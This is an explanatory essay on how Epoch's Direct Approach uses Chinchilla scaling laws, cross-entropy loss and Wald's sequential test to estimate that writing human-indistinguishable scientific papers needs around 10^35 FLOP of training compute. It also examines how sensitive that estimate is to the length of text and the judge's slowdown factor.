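# Estimating from scaling laws how much training compute an AI needs to write scientific papers reliably

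## What is being forecast, and what are loss and a scaling law?

Language models are computer programs that predict text. Their predictions improve in a regular way as developers use more computation to train them, and researchers describe that improvement with fitted formulas called scaling laws. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, extrapolated one of these formulas far beyond any model that existed at the time. They wanted to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model whose long texts, such as scientific papers, an expert could not reliably tell from a human's. Their estimate was a very wide range, and the only figure in it that became well known is 10^35 arithmetic operations.

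That number reached a large audience in December 2023 as a reason to doubt that scaling would work. It appeared in *Will scaling work?*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, written as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Skeptic argues that even "handwavy scaling curves", taken seriously, imply that training an AI "reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper" would take 10^35 operations. That was about nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than had been used to train the largest models of the day, and the Skeptic adds that the world has 100,000 times too little text to train such a model. Patel himself was more hopeful, and at the end of the essay he tentatively gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2040.

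In the Skeptic's argument, writing a scientific paper is the minimum ability an AI would need to automate AI research. An AI that can do research can help build its successor, so progress could continue even after companies can no longer afford ever larger training runs. But a footnote defines the ability more narrowly, as producing text as long as a scientific manuscript that nobody can distinguish from what a human might have written. The calculation behind 10^35 is directly about producing such text, which is a different accomplishment from doing research.

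### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that determine those probabilities.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on a very large body of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Developers then train the model in other ways, for example by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems. The scaling law behind the 10^35 figure describes only pretraining.

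The unit for all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A simple rule gives the total for a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To predict one token, a standard model uses each parameter in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^35 FLOP would use about 300 billion times as much compute.

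### Loss

Cross-entropy loss is the standard score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, in units called nats, so the loss is higher when p is lower. The model's cross-entropy loss is the average of these values over real text.

Suppose a model predicts the last two words of a text. It gives the correct first word a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 0.69 nats. It gives the correct second word a probability of 0.25, so the surprise is 1.39 nats. The loss is the average over the two words, 1.04 nats. If the model had given the second word 0.5 as well, the loss would have been 0.69. Lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about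 2.8, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely words.

No model can reach a loss of zero on real text, because people do not write predictably enough. Barnett (2021) explains this with coins in *Forecasting progress in language models*. Nobody can predict a fair coin with an average surprise below 0.69 nats per flip. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is easier to predict, and a forecaster who knows the odds averages 0.33 nats. The lowest possible average for a coin is its entropy, the unpredictability that remains even when the odds are known.

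A forecaster who believes the lopsided coin is fair gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each on every flip, and so averages a loss of 0.69 nats. Of that, 0.33 comes from the coin's randomness, and no amount of study can remove it. The other 0.37 (the figures are rounded) comes from the forecaster's mistaken belief about the coin, and study can remove all of it. Statisticians call this second part the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For language models, the first part is called irreducible loss and reflects how unpredictable human writing is. The second is called reducible loss and reflects what the model has yet to learn about that writing.

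### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the forerunner of the modern formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in 2020. They found that loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and compute, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law like this, each tenfold increase in the input shrinks the loss by the same factor. Their simplest curves had no floor, so if extended far enough they would reach a loss of almost zero, which the coin example rules out.

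Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor in 2022. People often call it the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its findings. It is the formula that Barnett and Besiroglu use:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters to capture every regularity in the text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. Hoffmann's team estimated E, A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and choosing the values that best fit the results.

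E is the loss at which the fitted curve flattens out for one family of models on one collection of text, mostly from the web. Treating E as the entropy of human writing requires an extra assumption because, for example, the loss of a model that can look back over only a limited stretch of text might level off above the true entropy. The loss could also level off at a different value for scientific papers than for web pages.

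The two penalty terms shrink slowly. Suppose α and β both equal one third, near the values Hoffmann's team fitted. Cutting the first penalty to a tenth then takes 1,000 times as many parameters, and cutting the second to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much text. Compute grows with the product of parameters and text, so cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes a million times as much compute.

If a developer enlarges the model but keeps the text fixed, the loss never falls below E + B/D^β, however many parameters the model has. Each compute budget has a best split between parameters and tokens, and developers call training at that split compute-optimal. Patel assumes that parameters and data grow roughly in proportion to each other, so the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. Nine more orders of magnitude of compute would then require about 30,000 times more text, which is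 close to the shortage that the Skeptic complains about.

A modest drop in loss may be worth a million times the compute for long pieces of work. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* borrows an analogy from chip manufacturing, where a product must survive hundreds or thousands of steps in a row. If each step works 99.9% of the time, a process of 1,000 steps succeeds 36.8% of the time. If each step works 99.99% of the time, the process succeeds about 90% of the time. Similarly, if a hard answer needs 1,000 tokens that are all mostly correct, a tiny gain on each token could turn a task from nearly hopeless into nearly solved.

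This arithmetic helps explain why a paper is so much harder to write than a paragraph, but it is a simplification. Loss is not a failure rate per token, because many surprising tokens are harmless and a few wrong ones ruin the paper. The arithmetic also treats errors as independent and impossible to correct. But a model may fail repeatedly at one kind of step it never learned, or it may notice a mistake and fix it.

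The scaling curve has a good record over the range that developers have tested. OpenAI reported that it had predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from smaller models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute, a successful extrapolation over four orders of magnitude. But getting to 10^35 FLOP from the largest models of 2023 required extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude.

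Even a perfectly reliable curve would only predict loss from compute. To estimate how much compute a model needs to write a paper, we also need a threshold, the loss at which a model could write one. That threshold can't be E, the obvious candidate, because if matching human writing means having no reducible loss, it would take infinite compute, as Barnett and Besiroglu point out. A finite estimate needs a threshold above E and a reason for choosing it.

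### Attempts to set a mark before 2023

Cotra (2020) faced this problem in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimates the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy. According to Barnett, Cotra considered extrapolating the performance of language models directly but set the idea aside because it was unclear which measure of performance to extrapolate. Cotra instead relied on comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. Both approaches assume that compute is the right way to measure progress in AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that assumption has held up well since 2020.

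One alternative was to skip loss and project benchmark scores. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* took the benchmark results that OpenAI had published for eight sizes of GPT-3 and estimated how larger models would do. Benchmarks are closer to useful work than next-token prediction is, but the scaling laws describe loss, so they don't directly predict benchmark scores.

In 2021 Barnett proposed a threshold for how well a model predicts text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated in the early 1950s that printed English has an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats). Barnett gathered the record results on several standard language-modelling benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each series over time, and calculated when the lines would reach values around Shannon's lower figure, which he called "human-level". In one version, the median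 date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, though one benchmark gave 2034.

Barnett listed several weaknesses at the time. He had borrowed entropy estimates for English in general instead of measuring the entropy of each benchmark, and he had no particular reason to expect straight lines. The scaling law makes the second weakness look serious. A straight line eventually crosses the entropy floor, whereas a power law approaches the floor ever more slowly and never reaches it. The trend Barnett extended was therefore bound to bend before it reached the level he projected.

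The label "human-level" was also a problem. Barnett acknowledged that a model with no reducible loss would be superhuman, since no person predicts text that well. Shannon's upper figure came from asking people to guess the next character, and GPT-3 had already beaten it by 2021. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* compares people and models on the same task, using a guessing game on a website, and reaches the conclusion in its title. Models passed the mark years ago, without being able to write a sound paper, if "human-level" means predicting the next token as well as a person does, and they will never reach it if the term means predicting text perfectly.

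Barnett came to think that he had given these difficulties too little attention in his first method. By early 2023 he had proposed instead that the loss that matters is slightly above E, and that one can find the gap by asking how much of a model's text a reader would need to see before recognising that a machine wrote it.

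## How can a model's loss say whether it could write a scientific paper?

Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a judge, a trained scientist who reads a manuscript one token at a time to decide whether a human or a model wrote it. The lower the model's reducible loss, the more text the judge needs to decide. They argue that if the judge typically needs more text than a whole paper contains, the model must have learned what it takes to write a paper. They call this method the Direct Approach because it works directly from scaling laws.

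### Loss as a measure of detectability

The method starts from the split that the lopsided coin illustrated. If p is the distribution of real text and q is the model's distribution, then

cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is the average over real text of ln(p/q), where p is the probability of the next token in human writing and q is the probability the model gives it. A judge needs the ratio p/q to tell whether a person or the model wrote a text. If people use a certain word twice as often as the model does in the same context, then seeing that word is two-to-one evidence for a human author. Reducible loss is therefore the average evidence per token of human text that a person wrote it.

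Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) had already made this connection in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, while studying machine-written misinformation. They considered a detector that reads n tokens and wrongly flags human-written text at a fixed rate. Its chance of missing a machine-written text shrinks roughly as e^(−n × KL). Halving a model's reducible loss therefore doubles the amount of text the detector needs to identify the model's writing equally reliably.

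To use this with a scaling law, Barnett and Besiroglu take L − E as the KL divergence, which requires the extra assumption that E is the true entropy of the text. If the true entropy were only 0.01 nats per token below E, a perfect judge could still identify the output of an infinitely large model after a few hundred tokens.

### How much a perfect judge must read

A perfect judge knows the exact probability of every token under both distributions. Its best procedure is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in 1943. According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, the original problem was to decide whether a batch of artillery shells met its specifications while testing as few shells as possible.

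The judge starts with even odds that a human wrote the text. After each token, they multiply the odds by the token's probability in human writing divided by its probability under the model. They stop when the odds reach a chosen level of confidence in either direction, such as 9 to 1 for 90% confidence.

Suppose the first word of a text has a probability of 0.02 in human writing and 0.01 under the model. The odds are then 2 to 1 in favour of a human author. The next word has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, which lowers the odds to 1.5 to 1. The third has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01, so the odds rise to 9 to 1 and the judge stops. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying odds. The three words contribute 0.69, −0.29 and 1.79 nats, for a total of 2.20, which is ln 9.

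Some words point the wrong way, as the second one did here, so the running total wanders up and down. But it drifts towards the right answer, and when the text is human its average step per token is the KL divergence. A theorem called Wald's identity then gives the expected length of the test, because the average total at the moment of stopping equals the average number of tokens multiplied by the average step. A judge who stops at 90% confidence ends at about +2.20 nine times out of ten and at −2.20 (the wrong answer) one time out of ten. The average is 1.76, so

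expected number of tokens ≈ 1.76 / reducible loss

For 90% confidence, a perfect judge needs to read an average of 1.76 tokens divided by the reducible loss in nats per token. That is about 18 tokens at a loss of 0.1 and about 176 at 0.01. For 99% confidence, the 1.76 becomes 4.50, so the judge must read about two and a half times as many tokens. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) uses 2.30, the logarithm of 10, as a rule of thumb. The choice of constant matters much less than the loss, because each halving of the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens needed.

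The coin from the previous section shows how good the formula's two approximations are. The real coin lands heads 90% of the time, and a bad imitation does so 50% of the time. A judge watches flips from one of the two. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the real coin by 1.8, and each tail divides them by 5. The judge can stop after four heads in a row. When the coin is the real one, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats per flip, and the formula predicts an average of 4.8 flips. The exact average is about 5.8, because the judge's accumulated evidence moves in large jumps and usually lands beyond the threshold instead of on it. This overshoot matters less when each observation provides little evidence, as most tokens from a very good model would.

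The second approximation is to use training loss, which measures how well the model predicts human text, even though the judge is reading text written by the model. For the bad imitation, the average evidence per flip is 0.37 nats when the flips come from the real coin and 0.51 when they come from the imitation. For a better imitation that lands heads 85% of the time, the averages are 0.011 and 0.012, and the judge needs around 150 flips in either case. Liu makes the same approximation for language models, on the grounds that the difference becomes small when the model is close enough to the human.

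Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average (*Sequential Detection*, Indian Institute of Science lecture notes, 2016). The formula therefore gives the least text, on average, that any reader needs, with or without software, when the text is the only evidence.

### k-performance

Barnett and Besiroglu measure a model's ability at a task by its k-performance, the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably distinguish the model's behaviour from that of a human expert doing the same task. For text, a sample is a token. They allow the judge to be as strong as one likes, with special tools or unlimited time.

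Barnett and Besiroglu use chess as an example. Suppose a model has a k-performance of 250 moves, meaning that a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell the model's play from another grandmaster's. Almost all chess games end well before that, so the grandmaster can rarely tell from one game. Barnett and Besiroglu conclude that we should expect the model to play about as well as a grandmaster, or possibly better. Similarly, a model whose k-performance exceeds the length of a paper should write papers about as well as a scientist.

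However, k is an average, and a judge can learn a lot from fewer than k tokens. If the evidence comes in many small steps, a perfect judge who reads exactly k tokens and then has to guess will be right about 83% of the time. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives a stricter standard. It shows that, over k tokens, the rate at which any judge flags the model's text differs from the rate at which the same judge flags human text by at most √(k × KL / 2), where KL is the divergence per token. For this bound to guarantee that no judge is right more than 55% of the time, the model's reducible loss must be at most 0.02/k, almost 90 times lower than the 1.76/k that the Direct Approach requires for a perfect judge. In the Direct Approach, "indistinguishable" therefore means only that, on average, the judge doesn't reach 90% confidence before the text runs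 out.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, raised the further complication of rare but glaring mistakes. Suppose a chess model plays exactly like a grandmaster except for one absurd move in every 250. Its k-performance is about 250, but 15% of its 40-move games will contain an absurd move. A paper-writing model that makes, on average, one such mistake per paper-length of text would spoil about 63% of its papers. The formula also assumes that the judge stops just as their confidence reaches the threshold, whereas a glaring mistake takes them from doubt to near-certainty in one step. Sempere didn't expect that assumption to introduce much error into the compute estimate. It matters more when interpreting the estimate, because one fatal error is enough to spoil a paper.

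### Human judges

No scientist knows the exact probability of every token. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this by dividing the evidence by a constant, which they call the slowdown factor:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio / slowdown

A judge with a slowdown factor of 10 needs ten tokens to become as confident as a perfect judge would after one. The amount of text they need grows in proportion:

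k ≈ slowdown × 1.76 / reducible loss

At a reducible loss of 0.01 nats per token, this judge needs around 1,760 tokens instead of 176. With a less perceptive judge, a model can reach a given k at a higher loss, and so with less compute. The factor's value is one of the largest unknowns in the estimate.

Barnett and Besiroglu also describe a judge who weighs evidence perfectly but notices only some of it. For example, someone trying to spot an AI-generated picture might look for obvious flaws, while a perfect judge could get strong evidence from a single pixel. If a judge notices a random tenth of the evidence, their average update per token is a tenth of the perfect judge's, the same as with a slowdown factor of 10. In general, the slowdown factor is one divided by the fraction of the evidence the judge notices.

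The two kinds of judge are the same only on average. When the judge who notices a tenth of the evidence feels 90% confident, they are right about 90% of the time. The judge who notices everything but divides it by 10 is far too cautious. When they feel 90% confident, which is odds of 9 to 1, the evidence they have seen justifies odds of 9^10 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, so they are almost never wrong.

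Sempere objected that people this slow would notice and learn to update faster. He suggested that real judges also make mistakes, taking some evidence for a human author as evidence for a machine and vice versa. A constant factor can roughly describe this too. If a judge misreads a random 45% of the evidence this way, the other 55% outweighs it by only 10% of all the evidence, so the judge's running total moves at a tenth of the normal speed on average, but the judge will be wrong much more often than they think.

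So it is safer to treat the slowdown factor as a ratio of reading lengths than as a theory of how people make judgements. Barnett and Besiroglu propose to measure it by revealing text to volunteers one word at a time until they are 90% confident, then comparing the number of words they read with the number calculated for a perfect judge. They predict that the ratio will be about the same for different models. The estimate depends on this prediction because it applies a single factor to models far better than any that people have tested.

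### From passing as human to being competent

So far, the calculation only covers whether a judge can identify a model's text. To draw a conclusion about the model's abilities, Barnett and Besiroglu rely on the premise that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model's papers contained worse reasoning than scientists' papers, a judge could use the bad reasoning to identify them. So if a good enough judge cannot identify the papers, their reasoning must be as good as the scientists'. Similarly, a model has in some sense learned to program if it writes long, original programs that are similar to human ones in every relevant respect, including whether they run.

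The idea goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The Direct Approach simplifies the game by having the judge only read, not ask questions. It adds a numerical link between how long a model can pass the test and the model's loss, and so its compute.

Cao and Vempala provide some theoretical support for linking loss to competence in this way. They study recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time while updating a working memory. They prove that minimising next-token loss can produce a model whose output can't be reliably told from the training text by any judge that is below a given size and examines k tokens at a time. The proof shows that any successful judge could be used to improve the model, because making the continuations it would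 flag as machine-written slightly less probable lowers the loss. So if a slightly larger model can't achieve a noticeably lower loss, no such judge exists. For example, if the training text consists of correct mathematical derivations, and a small network can check them, the resulting model will almost always write correct derivations of up to k tokens.

This result applies to an ideal training process that finds the lowest possible loss for a given size of network, which real training isn't guaranteed to do. Also, although the size of the network in the proof grows only moderately with k, the bound on its running time grows at least exponentially.

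Cao and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", which is much easier to check than to complete. An author can easily produce such sentences by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which computer scientists generally believe is infeasible for large enough numbers. A judge can check the answer with one multiplication. Scientific papers are somewhat similar, since the abstract comes first but its author usually knew the results before writing it. On text like this, more compute might reduce the loss much more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary web pages predicts.

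A model can be competent and still easy to distinguish from a human, so the converse of the premise is false. Barnett and Besiroglu point to Go, where a program can play extremely well in a style that no human shares. Likewise, a model could write excellent papers with odd phrasing that identifies it on the first page. Training it to imitate human habits as well would take more compute without improving the science. A developer might also find a way to make the model competent with less compute, such as rewarding it for correct results.

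For this reason, Barnett and Besiroglu present their result as an upper bound. If the premise holds, the compute needed to imitate scientists is enough to match them, and the true requirement could be much lower. Sempere thought their report should make this more obvious and described its result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

They call the bound "soft". It could fail if loss stops following the scaling law or if E is higher than the true entropy of the text. The human judge is another weak point. The premise is most convincing for a judge who would notice any defect, but the slowdown factor is based on one who misses most of the evidence. If what the judge misses is mostly harmless, such as a slight overuse of some words, the conclusion still holds. But if the judge also misses a subtle error in a proof, the model can pass without being competent, and the bound would be too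 low.

### Writing like a person and predicting like one

The Direct Approach is different from comparing humans and models at predicting the next token, which models already do better. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) gives the full results of the website guessing game, in which 60 people read random passages of web text and guessed each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data, and a model with 125 million parameters, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size, did better than every participant. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

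Accuracy only counts the top guess, so the researchers also estimated human perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, they showed 54 participants a passage with two candidates for the next token and asked how likely each was to be the real one. People did worse than small models by this measure too. The estimate is rough, because some participants found the scoring confusing and all were limited to 11 levels of confidence. The accuracy result also has a weakness, since people came considerably closer to the models when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. Other tokens may have been harder for people because they were unfamiliar with how the models split up text.

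An earlier, widely cited comparison gave humans a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, which would put people well ahead. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the human figure, which they traced to a study in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. That study fitted a curve to the ratings that weak language models received and extended it far beyond the data to estimate a "human" perplexity.

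People are worse at prediction than the models in these experiments but write better, which Shlegeris and colleagues explain by saying that the two tasks are very different. Predicting well requires giving a sensible probability to every plausible continuation and learning many details that don't affect whether a text is coherent, while writing well only requires finding one good continuation. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better partly because they store more general knowledge than a person can, and that a model that predicts well may still plan poorly.

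In the Direct Approach, people write and judge text but don't predict tokens. Human authors match the distribution of human text perfectly, by definition, however badly they would predict the next token. Similarly, a biased coin produces heads at exactly the right rate without predicting anything. A model can therefore have a much lower loss than any human predictor and still be easy to tell from a human author.

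### Tokens that depend on one another

The derivation above treated tokens as independent, like coin flips, but real tokens depend heavily on the text before them. The judge can handle this by using the probability of each token given everything that came earlier, and the logarithms still add up. The judge has to account for the dependence because, according to TU Berlin, a test that treats dependent observations as independent can make errors orders of magnitude more often than intended.

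But the formula also assumes that every token contributes the same amount of evidence on average. That holds for coin flips but not for text, where a token in an equation might reveal a lot and one in a stock phrase almost nothing. To justify using a single average, Barnett and Besiroglu model language as a stationary and ergodic process. Stationary means that the probability of any string of words is the same at every position in the text, and ergodic means that the frequency of any string settles at the same value in every sufficiently long text. Liu describes an ergodic speaker as someone with only one speech, so if you listen for long enough, you learn everything about how they talk.

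For such a process, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem says that the average surprise per token over one long text converges to the average over all texts. Barnett and Besiroglu apply a general form of it to the probabilities under the human distribution and under the model's. They subtract one average from the other and find that, after k tokens of human text, the judge's total is approximately

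ln(p/q) ≈ k × KL

where p and q are now the probabilities of the whole text. This is the same as for independent tokens, so the earlier formula for the length of the test still applies.

Language is not really stationary or ergodic, as Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, explains why with a thought experiment about picking a random book from a library. The word "bijection" will be common in a book about mathematics, and "fossil" in one about palaeontology. However long the book is, its word frequencies will reflect its topic and won't converge to those of the library as a whole.

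In the Direct Approach, an average loss can therefore hide large differences between subjects. Suppose a model's reducible loss is 0.002 nats per token on half of all papers and 0.018 on the other half. The average is 0.01, so the formula predicts that a perfect judge needs 176 tokens. But the judge needs about 880 tokens for the easier papers and fewer than 100 for the harder ones. A model could reach the target loss on average and still fail in the fields that matter most.

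Part of the argument works without assuming that language is stationary or ergodic. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved that when a model generates a long text and then scores it, the average surprise per token converges to the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew the tokens. Their proof only requires that no token the model can produce has a probability below some tiny minimum. So luck averages out over a long text even when tokens depend on each other in complicated ways. But the average can still approach different values for different texts, and the Direct Approach needs that value to be the same.

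One commenter argued that these assumptions probably make the method predict advanced AI too soon. People write about things that have happened in the world, and a model trained on text gets only the writing. If we count the preceding events as the first part of each text, the whole sequence probably isn't stationary or ergodic. The model can't predict the result of an experiment it has no information about, so this uncertainty becomes part of the irreducible loss. A model can then reach a very low reducible loss by inventing plausible results. A judge may not notice this from the text alone but would find out by contacting the laboratory. Barnett and Besiroglu allow their judge to use tools, so the judge could need far less text than the formula predicts, and a model would have to be better than its loss suggests to pass. Varshney and colleagues leave a similar gap in their theory of detection.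 They note that practical detectors of fake news often check whether a text is factually correct, and that it is unclear how to include this in the statistics.

The objection seems right about the direction of the bias, at least for papers that report new observations, but nobody has estimated how large the bias is. The commenter thought developers could fix the problem by letting models act and see what happens during training. This is easy to do in programming and mathematics, and the commenter expected faster progress there than in other fields.

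## Where does the figure of 10^35 FLOP come from?

The estimate comes from setting the loss that the scaling law predicts equal to the loss that the detection formula requires for a text as long as a paper, then solving for compute.

Patel does not show this calculation. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel thanks Barnett and Besiroglu for comments, and their report includes a chart of compute against length of text, so the number may have come from the chart or from them. Anyone can reproduce it to within about an order of magnitude from published constants and two guesses, about the length of a paper and about the judge.

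### From compute to loss

Hoffmann's team published its fitted constants in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). With these values, the law reads

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

A developer with a compute budget C can choose any number of parameters N and training tokens D for which 6ND = C. A larger model shrinks the first penalty, but it leaves less compute for reading text, so the second penalty grows. To find the best compromise, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) replaces D with C/(6N), differentiates the loss with respect to N and sets the result to zero. This gives the condition

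α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split, making the model 1% larger would therefore lower the loss by the same amount as training it on 1% more text. If one of the two helped more, the developer could improve the model by moving compute towards it. Combining this condition with 6ND = C gives

N = G × (C/6)^0.45

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^0.55

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) ≈ 1.34

The exponents 0.45 and 0.55 are β/(α+β) and α/(α+β). Barnett and Besiroglu omit the exponent 1/(α+β) from the formula for G, so their printed formula gives 1.20 instead of 1.34. Readers can check the calculation with Hoffmann's version, which includes the exponent. The wrong G would change the final compute estimate by less than 1%, because small changes in the split have almost no effect on the loss when the split is close to the best one.

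Putting the best N and D back into the law shows that both penalties shrink at the same rate as compute grows, so they add up to a single power law:

reducible loss ≈ 1,070 × C^(−0.154)

Liu arrives at the same formula. (The exponent is closer to 0.1535, which the figures below use.) The formula gives a reducible loss of 0.24 nats per token for Chinchilla, which was trained with about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and 0.14 for GPT-4, which Liu assumes used 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

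### From loss to 10^35

The next input is the length of a paper. Epoch AI, which later built an interactive forecasting model on the Direct Approach, uses a survey of 120 million papers that found an average length of 8.4 pages in 2014. At 500 words per page and three-quarters of a word per token, that is 5,600 tokens. (Epoch's footnote has the ratio upside down, as 0.75 tokens per word, but the total is right.)

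For the judge, suppose a slowdown factor of 10, which is Liu's assumption and one of the four values on Barnett and Besiroglu's chart. Suppose also that the judge stops at odds of 10 to 1, so that the constant in the detection formula is ln 10, or 2.30. Then

required reducible loss = 10 × 2.30 / 5,600 ≈ 0.0041 nats per token

and turning the power law around gives

compute = (1,070 / 0.0041)^(1/0.1535) ≈ 10^35.3 FLOP

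This is about twice Patel's figure, which is as close as anyone could expect from inputs this rough.

The required reducible loss is 34 times lower than the 0.14 that the law gives for GPT-4. Because most of the total loss is irreducible, a ten-billionfold increase in compute would lower the total by only 7%, from about 1.83 for GPT-4 to about 1.69 for the paper-writing model. The target is only 0.0041 above E, a constant that Hoffmann's team published to the nearest 0.01, so the assumption that E is the true entropy of the text has to hold very precisely.

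The table below repeats the calculation for other judges, and for both an average paper and a text of 21,000 tokens. The results are calculated from Hoffmann's published constants and are not figures that Epoch published.

| Slowdown factor | Required reducible loss, 5,600 tokens | Compute, 5,600 tokens | Compute, 21,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 0.00041 | 10^41.8 | 10^45.5 |
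| 10 | 0.0041 | 10^35.3 | 10^39.0 |
| 53 | 0.022 | 10^30.6 | 10^34.3 |
| 250 | 0.10 | 10^26.2 | 10^29.9 |

An AI needs anywhere from 10^26 to 10^42 FLOP of training compute to write the same paper, depending on who reads it. The lowest figure is less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, and the highest is more than a million times Patel's figure.

The longer text and the slowdown of 53 are Epoch's own central guesses. In a poll, its staff put 80% probability on a model having to sustain between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, which implies a median of about 21,000. The median slowdown was 53.1. Together these medians give 10^34.3 FLOP, which is within an order of magnitude of the simpler calculation, although each differs from the corresponding input there by a factor of about four or five.

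The agreement is partly luck. Only the ratio of text length to slowdown enters the formula, so assuming a longer text can offset assuming a less perceptive judge. This ratio is the number of tokens that would have to get past a perfect judge, and it is 560 in the simple calculation and about 400 with Epoch's medians. The figure of 10^35 FLOP is therefore the training compute needed for a model to write about 500 tokens that a perfect judge can't tell from human writing. The rest of the estimate depends on how those tokens convert into pages read by a scientist.

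The stopping rule matters less. Replacing Liu's 2.30 with 1.76, the constant for 90% confidence, lowers the required loss and raises the compute estimate by about three-quarters of an order of magnitude, to 10^36.0 FLOP in the simple calculation and 10^35.1 with Epoch's medians. A more demanding judge makes the model's task easier, because a judge who requires 99% confidence has to read more before deciding. At that threshold, the estimate for the average paper is only 10^33.4 FLOP.

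Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* checks the figure by running Epoch's own notebook for the method, which samples from whole distributions instead of using medians. The median requirement came out at about 10^36 FLOP. It fell to about 10^34 with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024).

All of these figures come from applying the law far outside the range where it was measured. In the experiments where Hoffmann's team fixed the compute budget and varied the model size, the largest budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, almost 14 orders of magnitude below the answer. The team's table of projections stops at a model with 10 trillion parameters, which needs between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on held-out training runs and found that its predictions got worse as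 the gap in compute between those runs and the ones used to fit it grew.

### Why the answer moves so much

The range is huge because the exponent is small. The compute needed is inversely proportional to the gap between the model's loss and E, raised to the power 1/0.1535, or about 6.5. If the text is ten times longer, or the judge ten times sharper, the gap must be ten times smaller, which takes 10^6.5 (about three million) times as much compute. Halving the gap takes about 90 times as much.

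A rough guess about the inputs therefore makes the compute estimate too imprecise to be useful. Changing the estimate of how perceptive a scientist is by a factor of three changes the training compute by three orders of magnitude. With the slowdown fixed at 53, varying only the length of text across Epoch's 80% range gives estimates from 10^27.6 to 10^41.0 FLOP.

The formula also implies that the length of text a model can sustain grows as compute to the power 0.154. This relationship is a straight line on Barnett and Besiroglu's chart only because both axes are logarithmic, though they call it linear. Liu's rule of thumb is that 100 times the compute doubles the length.

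The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this kind of steepness in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He uses OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. On the chart he examines, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists seldom see powers above 3 in methods they consider practical, and Ord compares growth this steep with that of brute-force search. He concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

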